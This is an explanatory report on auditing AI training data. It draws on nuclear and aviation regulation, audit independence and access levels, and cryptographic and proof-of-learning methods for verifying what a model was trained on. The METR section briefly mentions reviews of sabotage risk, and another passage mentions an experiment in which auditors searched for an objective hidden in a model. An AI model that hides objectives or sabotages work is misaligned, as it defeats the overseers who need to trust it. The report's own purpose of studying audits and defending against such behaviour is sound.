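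One question Adelard left open is how assessors should check a specification contained in the training data. With hand-written software, they read each requirement and judge whether it is right, but with the weld classifier they would have to judge whether 20,000 labelled films (an illustrative number) together describe what the firm wants.

The nuclear industry has a precedent for treating data this seriously. A study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations wanted licensees to show that the plant stayed safe through every change to its computers. It wanted the same for recalibration data, which it called "just another form of software". ONR's current check on the design and production processes includes the adequacy of the specification. If the training data is most of the specification, assessors could reasonably interpret this check as including a review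 of the data.

### Why learned models weaken both legs

Five years later, Adelard reported that learned models cause problems for both legs. Production excellence depends on knowing what good practice is, and AI developers still experiment with their methods, which vary with the algorithm, the data and the available computing power. Any standard could soon be out of date. Even a good standard might achieve less than one for ordinary software, where each phase of development gives engineers a chance to find and remove faults from earlier phases. Most learned models lack traceability, which makes such faults hard to find.

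In the independent leg, static analysis still works on the code around the model. For the trained model, assessors can often use only black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Adelard doubts this will be enough, for the same reasons it doubts testing in general.

The black-box problem mainly affects the check on the final software, so assessors can still examine the production process, including how the developers gathered and labelled the data. They can also assess the test programme, which for a learned model means asking where the test data came from and what it leaves out. A data review would therefore contribute to two of the three elements of independent confidence building. ONR also expects analysis of the finished product, which a data review would not replace.

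Adelard concludes that a learned model cannot currently reach the same reliability as conventional software. Licensees may still be able to justify using one, because British law requires them to make risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and a model that sometimes fails could reduce the overall risk. For example, sending a robot that makes mistakes into a radioactive area may be preferable to sending a person.

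Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes that regulators grade AI/ML systems by how much they do without a person, what happens when they fail, and whether anyone would notice the failure. If a failure would significantly affect safety, the proposed rating is medium when monitors or people can easily detect it and high when they can't. A missed crack is hard to detect because a wrongly cleared film looks much like a correctly cleared one. Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase of the route map.

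### The sandbox on weld films and waste

ONR has since discussed real proposals with the companies behind them. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project with the Environment Agency, two other regulators and four nuclear companies. A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a proposal before anyone applies for approval. The participants held workshops and drew up mock assurance cases around three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it continues to do so.

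Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C proposed a system much like the invented weld classifier. One model would sort radiographs into cleared films and films with defects. A second would separate acceptable defects from those needing action. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but check the cleared films only periodically.

The target is to detect 90 percent of actionable defects with 95 percent confidence, which is the current industry standard. This is far easier to test than ONR's limit for reactor protection. On an illustrative set of 100 defective test films, the invented classifier could miss four and still meet the target. Five misses would be too many, because a model that detects exactly 90 percent of defects would miss five or fewer about 5.8 percent of the time, and 95 percent confidence allows only 5 percent.

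The dangerous errors would be among the cleared films, which the radiographer checks least. Suppose the model wrongly clears four defective films and the radiographer rereads one in twenty cleared films. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the four is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19 percent. Periodic checks of that size might reveal that a model had become much worse, but they would catch few individual defects.

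A data reviewer would also question the lack of normal images. ONR reports that the developers train and test their models only on pictures of each type of defect, yet one model has to separate clear films from defective ones. There may be a good explanation. For example, the sound metal around each defect may give the model enough to learn from. But a test without normal films cannot measure how often the model would flag a sound weld, and nobody would learn this from the detection rate alone.

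Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites, brought two proposals about waste. In one, a model would analyse video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is, and an operator would use the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage skip. The training data did not yet exist, and the preliminary target was to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly.

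The other proposal is to have a model pick out particular items so that intermediate-level waste can be separated from low-level waste. The present manual process makes no errors in this sorting, while the model detects about 80 percent of the items. A gamma detector that uses no AI would check the radioactivity of the items the model identifies. As ONR describes the arrangement, this would catch an item the model picked out wrongly but not necessarily one it missed.

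ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would conflict with existing regulation, though approval would depend on the detailed designs. It expected training data on defects to be scarce because good manufacturing produces few defective welds, so developers may need films from other applications or synthetic images. It also foresaw that outside suppliers might cite intellectual property when a licensee asks for evidence about their models and training data.

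ONR seems more relaxed than Adelard about revalidation after a change. It wants developers to work out which changes need complete revalidation, since not all do. Adelard has a stricter rule for changes to the training inputs, but the two positions are compatible if ONR is thinking of maintenance or small changes to equipment. Adelard's rule seems safer for a licensee that retrains its model.

The sandbox did not test whether independent assessment works. ONR reports no trial in which outside assessors examined a trained model or its data, and says the findings came from discussions and are not a formal regulatory position. The project also covered only models that perform a single task, learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

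### What three regulators agreed

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators had already set out some common ground in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), which is neither requirements nor formal guidance. They sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. If a failure could be serious but someone has time to check the output, the regulators expect a robust checking process. If nobody has time, either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must contain its failures. A weld classifier seems to allow time for checking, since inspectors can reread a film before the plant relies on the weld. In the sandbox proposal, however, nobody would reread most of the cleared films.

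The three regulators also wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems. A target of 90 percent detection at 95 percent confidence is consistent with these statements if it applies only to films like those in the test set. Testers can estimate how often the model fails on such films, but they cannot tell from that estimate whether future films will be similar. A data reviewer can help to judge that by comparing the sources of the test films with the conditions in which the model will be used.

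Because the regulators doubt that anyone can establish the reliability of the model itself, they seek assurance from the "architecture", meaning the equipment and people around the model rather than its internal layers. For example, conventional software could restrict the model's outputs to a safe range, or an independent system could take over if the model fails. But the designers of such safeguards need to know how the model is likely to fail, so they have a reason to examine its data. The regulators give the example of moving a weld-inspection model from one type of metal to another. Whether it still works depends heavily on the data used to train, validate and test it.

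ONR (2024) applies the same thinking in its policy on AI. Where conventional measures can control the risk, the licensee only has to show that an AI failure could not cause harm. Where the AI performs a critical function, ONR expects a much fuller explanation of how it works. When ONR published the policy in April 2024, nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector was using AI for critical safety functions.

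### Aviation and nuclear practice compared

| | Aviation | UK nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who is independent of whom | For some objectives, the checker must be someone other than the developer, but can be a colleague. Authorities audit samples. | Assessors are independent of the suppliers and specifiers. The licensee arranges their work, and ONR judges the safety case. |
| What they examine | Mainly the process and its records, along with test results. For learned models, EASA adds measurements of the trained and installed versions. | The finished product, the production process and the test programme. |
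| How rigour increases | Levels E to A, according to the worst effect of a failure. Higher levels have more objectives and need more independence. | Classes 3 to 1, and the reliability that the licensee claims. |
| What they ask about training data | EASA has a list of objectives, which the applicant carries out. | ONR's guide has no such list, but assessors must check the specification and the tests. |
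| What they accept for learned models | EASA will at first accept level C or below, with no learning in service. | ONR has no separate limit for AI and judges each case by the safety claim. |

In 1997 the study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations recommended a review of how the British nuclear industry organised independent assessment, taking account of practice elsewhere. It gave the example of the American system of Designated Engineering Representatives, in which the Federal Aviation Administration authorises engineers, often employees of the manufacturer, to approve work on its behalf. These engineers know the product well and probably cost less than a separate team, but they are closer to the builder than ONR's assessors are. That could be a problem when reviewing training data, because the reviewer may have to tell the builder that years of labelling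 were wrong.

The nuclear approach would give an independent data review more weight than EASA's would. It treats outside assessment as a separate part of the justification, and the licensee must report in the safety case what the assessors found and how it dealt with their findings. If the assessors found many mislabelled films, this would cast doubt on the whole production process, and the licensee would have to do more than correct the labels. A favourable review could also matter more, because ONR judges the case as a whole, whereas EASA's present limit of level C would apply however good the data was.

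EASA gives the data itself more attention than ONR does. It tells applicants what to check, from the origin of each image to the separation of training and test sets, while a nuclear licensee has to work out much of this itself and persuade ONR that its checks are sufficient. The obvious way to combine the two approaches is to have assessors with the independence ONR requires check the data against EASA's objectives. They would still need to measure the finished model's performance, because neither regulator would accept good data as a substitute for that evidence.

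## Setting the questions, choosing the reviewers and giving them access

Suppose the weld firm asks outside assessors to check its training data. The question "Is the data good?" is too vague to investigate, because data that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. The assessors first need to know what the firm claims about its model, which records should support each part of the claim, and what they would find in those records if the claim were false. They also need enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them.

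### Turning a claim into questions

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), provides a method for setting many of the review's questions. It divides the assurance work into six stages: scoping the safety claim, setting requirements for the model, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developers produce specified records and use them to fill in a template for part of the safety case. The templates break a broad claim into narrower ones until a specific document or test result can support each one.

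The claim for the invented weld classifier is that it flags at least 90 percent of the films that show a defect needing repair (an illustrative figure, like the others in this example). The first stage is to ask where such a figure comes from. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) answers the same question for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. It starts from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that people would accept, allows for how many signs the car passes and how many video frames show each one, and concludes that the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The car can miss a sign in some frames because it gets several chances to detect it, whereas the weld classifier gets one film, so a miss is final unless a later check catches it.

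Suppose the firm makes 10,000 welds a year and 200 of them need repair. A classifier that just met the 90 percent target would wrongly clear 20 of those, and a radiographer who reread one cleared film in twenty would find about one of them. If the plant's engineers could tolerate only four misses a year from the classifier, its miss rate could be no more than 2 percent. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the firm would need to test the classifier on at least 149 defective films with no misses, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05, but it has only 100 such films. With these illustrative numbers, the assessors would find a serious gap in the safety case before looking at any training images.

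The second stage turns the target into testable requirements. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on both ordinary performance and robustness, meaning performance on inputs somewhat unlike the training data. They warn that a system can meet a single overall measure and still behave in unintended ways. The stop-sign example does not fit this advice well, because it sets separate limits on missed signs, false alarms and position errors, then combines them into one score. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that a passing score satisfies all three limits, but keeping the limits separate would be simpler. For the weld classifier, a combined score could hide a rise in missed defects if false alarms fell at the same time.

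In the third stage, developers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, and log how they met those requirements. The stop-sign images came from Germany but the car would drive in Britain, so the developers had to find and remove signs that British roads do not have. They also had too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. An assessor can use log entries like these to decide what to check, such as whether the synthetic rain resembles real rain.

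The table applies all six stages to the weld claim.

| Stage | Narrower claim | Records to ask for | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The 90 percent target is strict enough for this plant. | The hazard analysis, and the share of misses that later checks should catch | Nobody can explain where the target came from. |
| Requirements | The target covers the right defects and conditions. | The model's safety requirements, and comments from welding experts | "Defect" has no minimum size. |
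| Data | The films are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. | The data requirements, the log of how the firm made the data set, its checks, and the films | There are no cracked welds in thick steel. |
| Learning | The firm chose this model for reasons connected with missed defects. | The development log and internal test results | The log covers only the winning run. |
| Verification | The model meets the target on films the developers never saw. | The verification films, the results and a log of who had access | Developers used the same films to choose between models. |
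| Deployment | The installed version performs as well on the plant's equipment. | The list of assumptions about equipment, and tests after installation | The plant has bought a different scanner. |

The weld firm could have trouble with the verification row. AMLAS divides the held-out data in two. Developers use one part, the internal test data, to choose between candidate models. They never see the other part, the verification data, which a separate team collects to make the model fail in realistic ways. The firm has a single set of 5,000 test images (an illustrative number). If its engineers compared candidates on that set, it is internal test data and the firm has no verification data. The assessors could then collect new films from another workshop and keep them from the developers.

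The list of questions also has to stay open to additions after deployment. Paterson and colleagues report that when clinicians began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The weld classifier could have a similar problem when a film shows two defects, because flagging the film counts as a success even if the model responded only to the less serious one.

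Teams have applied AMLAS to satellite wildfire alerts, emergency braking for pedestrians and advice on treating sepsis. These studies show that engineers can complete the templates, but not that completed templates distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. Like Adelard, Hawkins and colleagues do not expect good data to guarantee a safe model, so they ask developers to show only that the data makes one possible.

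A template also encourages people to look for supporting evidence, because its top line already states that the model is safe. Assessors can resist this by writing the last column of the table before they see the records, which commits them to what would count as a failure.

### Choosing the reviewers

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware, separates three aspects of independence:

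- Technical: the reviewers took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
- Managerial: the reviewers belong to a separate organisation, decide for themselves what to examine, and report without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial: someone outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developers cannot weaken the review by cutting its funds.

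Reviewers can have one kind of independence without the others. An inspector from the weld firm's second factory may never have seen the films or the model, but still reports to the same managing director. An outside consultant reports to nobody at the firm, but may hope the firm will renew the contract. The independence that DO-178C requires is mainly technical, since a colleague can provide it. ONR's independent assessors have more managerial independence, but the licensee may still pay their fees.

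The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how formally independent arrangements can fail. The FAA allowed some Boeing employees to approve parts of the aircraft's design on its behalf, and by the end of the programme it had delegated most of the certification plans to them. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing hired, paid and managed them.

The US House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software that pushes the nose down activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several employees with delegated authority knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents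 reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The employees had the technical knowledge to recognise the danger but lacked the managerial and financial independence that might have made it easier to speak up. FAA engineers had much more of both kinds of independence, but that did not help when Boeing later made the software more powerful at low speed, because key FAA staff did not know about the change. Independent reviewers can easily miss a problem if the only people who know about it work for the builder.

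This case shows that a builder's employees can know of a serious hazard, hold formal authority to act on it, and leave the regulator uninformed. It does not prove that delegation always fails, since it involved one aircraft and delegation had helped to certify many airliners with good safety records. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more say over who may hold delegated authority and protected those employees' contact with FAA staff.

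*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, with stronger safeguards built into the new auditing profession. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or from a developer to an auditor. Audit firms would also limit how much of their income comes from any one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10 or 15 percent, but Brundage and colleagues suspect it may have to be higher for AI auditors because there are so few leading AI companies.

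They also point out that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because auditors may still expect a favourable report to win them the next contract. They want the field to find ways of paying auditors that do not rely on the audited company. For the weld firm, a fairly easy option is for the plant that buys the welds to choose and pay the assessors, since the plant will suffer if the classifier misses defects. Even then, assessors who share the developers' training and habits may make the same mistakes.

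### What each level of access lets a reviewer conclude

Documents are the easiest thing to share. A reviewer who has only documents can find contradictions, missing steps and weak arguments, but has to assume that the documents are true. With each further kind of access, the reviewer has to assume less.

| Access | What reviewers can establish | What may still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the argument is complete and consistent | Whether the documents are accurate |
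| Documents and queries to the model | How often the model fails on films the reviewers supply | Failures on kinds of film they did not think to try, and the causes of failures |
| Also samples of data and training logs | Approximate rates of common errors, such as wrong labels | Rare errors, and problems outside the sample |
| All data, code and weights, and interviews with staff | Whether training and test films overlap, how the firm made its choices, and whether repeating the training gives a similar model | Failures in conditions that nobody recorded, and material that the firm has hidden |

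A random sample can easily miss rare labelling errors. Suppose, as before, that inspectors marked 30 cracked welds as sound, and that these are among 19,600 training films labelled sound (illustrative numbers). A random sample of 500 would contain none of the 30 about 46 percent of the time. A reviewer with all the films and permission to run the model could instead sort the films labelled sound by the model's score and start with those it rates most likely to show cracks. If the firm picks the 500 films itself, the reviewer learns mainly about the films the firm was willing to show.

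*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed argument about access. It compares black-box access, which allows only queries, with white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, and adds "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. A reviewer can have one kind of access without another. For example, a reviewer with all the weights of the weld classifier but none of the films still cannot check the labels.

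Like Adelard, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests cannot rule out failures. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors think of, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the outputs on those cases without fixing the cause. Auditors who have the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most disturb the output, rather than search for them by trial and error. They can also look for information the model should not be using. In the weld example, they might train a second, simple model to predict from the network's internal values which workshop took the film. If it does no better than chance, that is some evidence that the classifier does not rely on the workshop, though a better model might have succeeded.

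Many of these white-box methods are still research tools, and their value for a particular product is uncertain. The argument for giving reviewers access to the data is stronger, because they can't find out how many inspectors labelled each film by querying the model. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, in widely used training sets whose users had overlooked it. Anthropic later tested the value of different kinds of access directly by asking teams to find an objective it had hidden in a model.

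AI companies have sometimes argued against giving reviewers this kind of access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about source code, but its argument does not extend to the training data.

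Black-box tests do have an advantage over documents. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they show how the system itself behaves, so an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum access may not be enough. For the weld classifier, the films would show whether cracks in thick steel are missing from the training data, and querying the model would show whether it can detect them anyway.

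### What EU law lets a reviewer see

The European Union's AI Act gives some outside reviewers a legal right to this kind of access. For certain high-risk systems, a notified body, which is an organisation that a government has designated to assess products, must approve the system before it goes on the market. Annex VII of the Act sets out what the notified body may see:

- It examines the technical documentation, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
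- Where relevant and necessary for its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- It can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request, and only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

The order suits this purpose because the data comes before the weights. Annex VII also requires the provider to retrain a system that fails the Act's requirements on training data before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data.

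Few systems will receive such a review, however. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and for nearly all of them the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems are the exception, but their providers can still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied recognised European standards. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the body that assesses the product also assesses the AI, with the same rights to data and models. Aviation has its own rules. The invented weld classifier probably wouldn't be reviewed either, because a tool that inspects welds in a factory is unlikely to count as a safety component of the finished product.

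The Act's rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Notified bodies therefore have little or no experience of using these powers.

### What outside evaluators see at AI companies

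Developers of the largest AI models have mostly given access voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. Some of METR's conclusions depended on facts about training that it could not learn from the model's answers, such as whether training had made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. METR asked OpenAI to confirm these points in an "assurance checklist" and relied on the company's replies. It therefore reviewed OpenAI's statements about training without the records that would prove them. Such a review still has some value, because a specific question is harder to evade than a general one and a false answer could later embarrass the company.

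OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the redacted material included details of the checklist, but none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust METR on this, and METR itself relied on OpenAI's unverified statements about the training.

METR has since had more access. Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

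Even a review of an argument on paper can produce an unfavourable result. METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, which METR judged provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully.

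METR staff had the deepest access so far when they worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They saw training measurements, computing budgets, test results for unreleased models and internal forecasts, and they interviewed researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

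The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

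That is a reasonable ground for keeping the details from the public, but it means nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's interpretation. This matters because, according to METR, much of the evidence allowed several plausible readings, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies give the full audit report to their boards and sometimes to regulators, and publish only a redacted version. At their higher levels of assurance, an oversight body would also read the full report and could inspect the audit itself.

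METR has strong technical independence under the IEEE 1012 distinctions, and it reached its own conclusions. Its financial independence is harder to classify. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. It also needs their permission to see anything private. Anthropic granted METR its deepest access a few months after METR had criticised the company's risk report. This suggests that evaluators do not always lose access after criticising a company, but one company's decision is weak evidence about what others would do.

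Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit to make such arrangements more regular. The first takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model, read some internal documents, and accept the company's written statements about training. At the second, which takes months, auditors also see samples of the training logs and parts of the training data, and repeat some of the company's tests. Auditors get all the training data and full access to the models only at the third level, which takes several years. At the fourth, several teams would monitor the company continuously and try to detect deliberate deception.

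In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable, and they counted METR's review of the pilot sabotage report among its first examples. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. A full examination of training data, which the AI Act allows a notified body where necessary, was therefore not yet achievable for the largest models. One obstacle is that a large language model's training text is far too big for anyone to read in full. By contrast, the weld firm's 20,000 reduced images would fit into about 5 gigabytes (an illustrative figure that assumes one byte per pixel), so its assessors could copy all of them in minutes.

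### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies worry that reviewers will leak valuable data or weights. Casper and colleagues recommend keeping the material on the company's own computers. Reviewers could work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or send programs to run on those computers and receive only the results. Reviewers could prepare by practising on a mock version of the model and data. Confidentiality agreements would add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues observe that employees may be a greater risk than reviewers, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

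Some of these remedies are ordinary business practice. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a separate "clean team" study confidential records in a closed environment. More technical solutions are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the evaluators' tests, but the trial involved only small systems not in commercial use.

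Privacy can be harder to reconcile with a useful review. Weld films may contain little personal information beyond an inspector's initials, but medical images contain patients' personal information. The usual remedy is to remove identifying details before sharing the data, but this could hide the fault the reviewer is looking for. In Adelard's example of a model that learns to recognise the hospital name printed on an image, a reviewer who received copies without the names would see nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore see a sample of the images exactly as the model received them, if necessary on the hospital's premises, even if they do most of their work on anonymised copies.

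Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their first level, about $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the highest two. A review of the weld classifier should cost much less. If an experienced radiographer needs two minutes per film, rereading all 20,000 training films would take about 17 working weeks. Rereading the 400 labelled defective and a random 1,000 of the others would take about 47 hours. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the firm could afford at least the smaller check.

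Hawkins and colleagues would match the reviewers' independence to how critical the model is, from a separate team to a separate organisation, and the firm could decide on access in the same way. Documents and a modest sample of the data might be enough if the classifier only suggested which films a radiographer should read first, but the assessors would need all the data if it cleared films that nobody would read again.

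The firm may still refuse access. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason. The weld assessors could apply the same rule to each row of their table. If the firm withheld its films, they would record the claim about the data as unsupported, however good the test results looked.

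## Checking that the records describe the deployed model

Assessors who find nothing wrong with the weld firm's films and labels have learned something about the classifier only if the version now running in the plant was trained on exactly that data. The records can be wrong by accident. If an engineer corrected some labels after the last training run, or copied last year's file to the plant's computer, the records would describe a different model from the one in use. A firm could also mislead the assessors on purpose, by training on films it never showed them or leaving out films it claims to have used. Simple checks catch most accidental errors, and the more demanding methods exist because developers might lie about what they trained on.

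### The chain from film to plant

In the invented example, the chain starts with the raw scans, which the firm cleans, shrinks and splits into training, validation and test sets. The firm then runs the training code on the training images, using settings that include the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices. The code saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as it runs. Engineers choose one checkpoint as the final weights and convert it into the file that the plant's computer loads.

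Assessors can check most of these steps by repeating them. If they run the firm's scripts on the raw scans, they should get the same cleaned images and splits, bit for bit. Where people corrected labels by hand, the assessors need a log of the changes. Training is difficult to repeat exactly because small differences in the order of the arithmetic usually give two runs slightly different weights.

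### What hashes and signatures establish

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and designers choose the function so that finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. A manifest lists files with their hashes. A signed manifest also carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

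If the assessors recompute the hashes and they all match, the files have not changed since someone signed the manifest. The signature alone does not show when that was, so the firm should deposit the manifest with an outsider before training begins. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that developers use a Merkle tree to publish such a commitment to their data, starting weights and architecture. A Merkle tree hashes each file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash represents the whole collection. With a collection of 20,000 films, for example, the firm could prove that a particular film is included by revealing that film and 15 hashes.

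Matching hashes do not prove that anyone used the files. The firm could, for example, sign a manifest of 20,000 films, train on those and 2,000 others, and add the resulting weights to the manifest. Every hash would match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a commitment without further proof as a declaration of intent with no tie to physical work. It is still useful because the firm cannot later edit the films or checkpoints undetected.

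### Repeating the training

The most direct test is to retrain the model from the record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reject this for large models because a government that did it routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The weld classifier is small enough to retrain. If training takes ten hours on one machine (an illustrative figure), the assessors could do it overnight.

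The assessors would then have to compare two slightly different sets of weights. Similar test scores would be weak evidence of a match, since a model trained on 2,000 extra films might score about the same. For a model this small, it would be simpler to install the version that the assessors trained. That version would also have to pass the firm's tests, but nobody would need to trust the firm's account of the original run.

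Larger models need a cheaper check. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed one, originally to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data went into each step, the hashes of that data and the settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps up to the next, and accepts the segment if

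$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \le \tau$$

where $W$ is the recorded checkpoint at the end of the segment, $W'$ is the verifier's own result, and $\tau$ is a tolerance for differences between machines. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail, and if it is too loose, false records pass. Jia and colleagues had the verifier repeat the segments with the largest changes in weights, where they expected forgeries to be easiest to detect.

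The method requires little extra computing from the developer but a lot of storage. If the weld firm saved 500 checkpoints of 100 megabytes each (illustrative figures), they would take up 50 gigabytes. The method can also reveal most of the data to the verifier, even though in principle the developer shares only the data for the segments being checked. Suppose training passes over the films 50 times, in a new random order each time, and the verifier repeats a tenth of each pass. By the formula of Jia and colleagues, the verifier would need to see $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5 percent, of the films.

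Researchers have since defeated some proof-of-learning schemes, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

### How many segments to repeat

A verifier who chooses segments at random can calculate the chance of catching a false record. Let the run have $N$ segments, of which $m$ are false, meaning that the recorded data and settings do not lead from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier repeats $k$ different segments. The first choice misses the false ones with probability $(N-m)/N$, the next with probability $(N-m-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing them all, so

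$$P(\text{catch}) = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-m-i}{N-i} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^{k}$$

The approximation is good when $k$ is small compared with $N$. For the weld classifier, with an illustrative 500 segments, the exact formula gives these chances:

| False segments | 10 repeated | 50 repeated | 150 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 83% |
| 25 | 40% | 93% | 99.99% |

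To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of five false segments, the verifier would have to repeat 225 of the 500, which is nearly half the training. The share that must be repeated is smaller for longer runs. If 1 percent of the segments are false, about 300 repeats give the same 95 percent chance whether the run has thousands or millions of segments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same arithmetic to check individual numbers within a training step. With 4,605 numbers chosen at random, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the numbers is about $10^{-20}$.

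These figures hold only if the developer fixes the records before the verifier chooses which segments to repeat. Otherwise the developer could prepare honest records for just those segments. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore has verifiers sample from records that the developer has already committed to. The formula also assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it, but a change smaller than the tolerance may go undetected. A firm that used its undisclosed films in a single segment would escape 50 random repeats nine times out of ten.

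### Testing which data the developer used

Choi and colleagues defined proof-of-training-data, a stricter standard than proof-of-learning. The developer must convince a verifier that a particular data set produced the weights, and the proof must hold even if a dishonest developer is willing to spend more on computing than the original training cost. They kept proof-of-learning's method of repeating segments of training and added two checks.

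In one method, the developer derives the random seed from the training data. The developer hashes every item, joins the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result to get the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, so a developer cannot later substitute another data set that still fits the recorded checkpoints.

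The other check relies on memorisation. Just after training on an item, a model usually has a lower loss on it than on similar items it did not train on. For an item $d$ and weights $W$, the verifier calculates

$$M(d, W) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \ell(v, W) - \ell(d, W)$$

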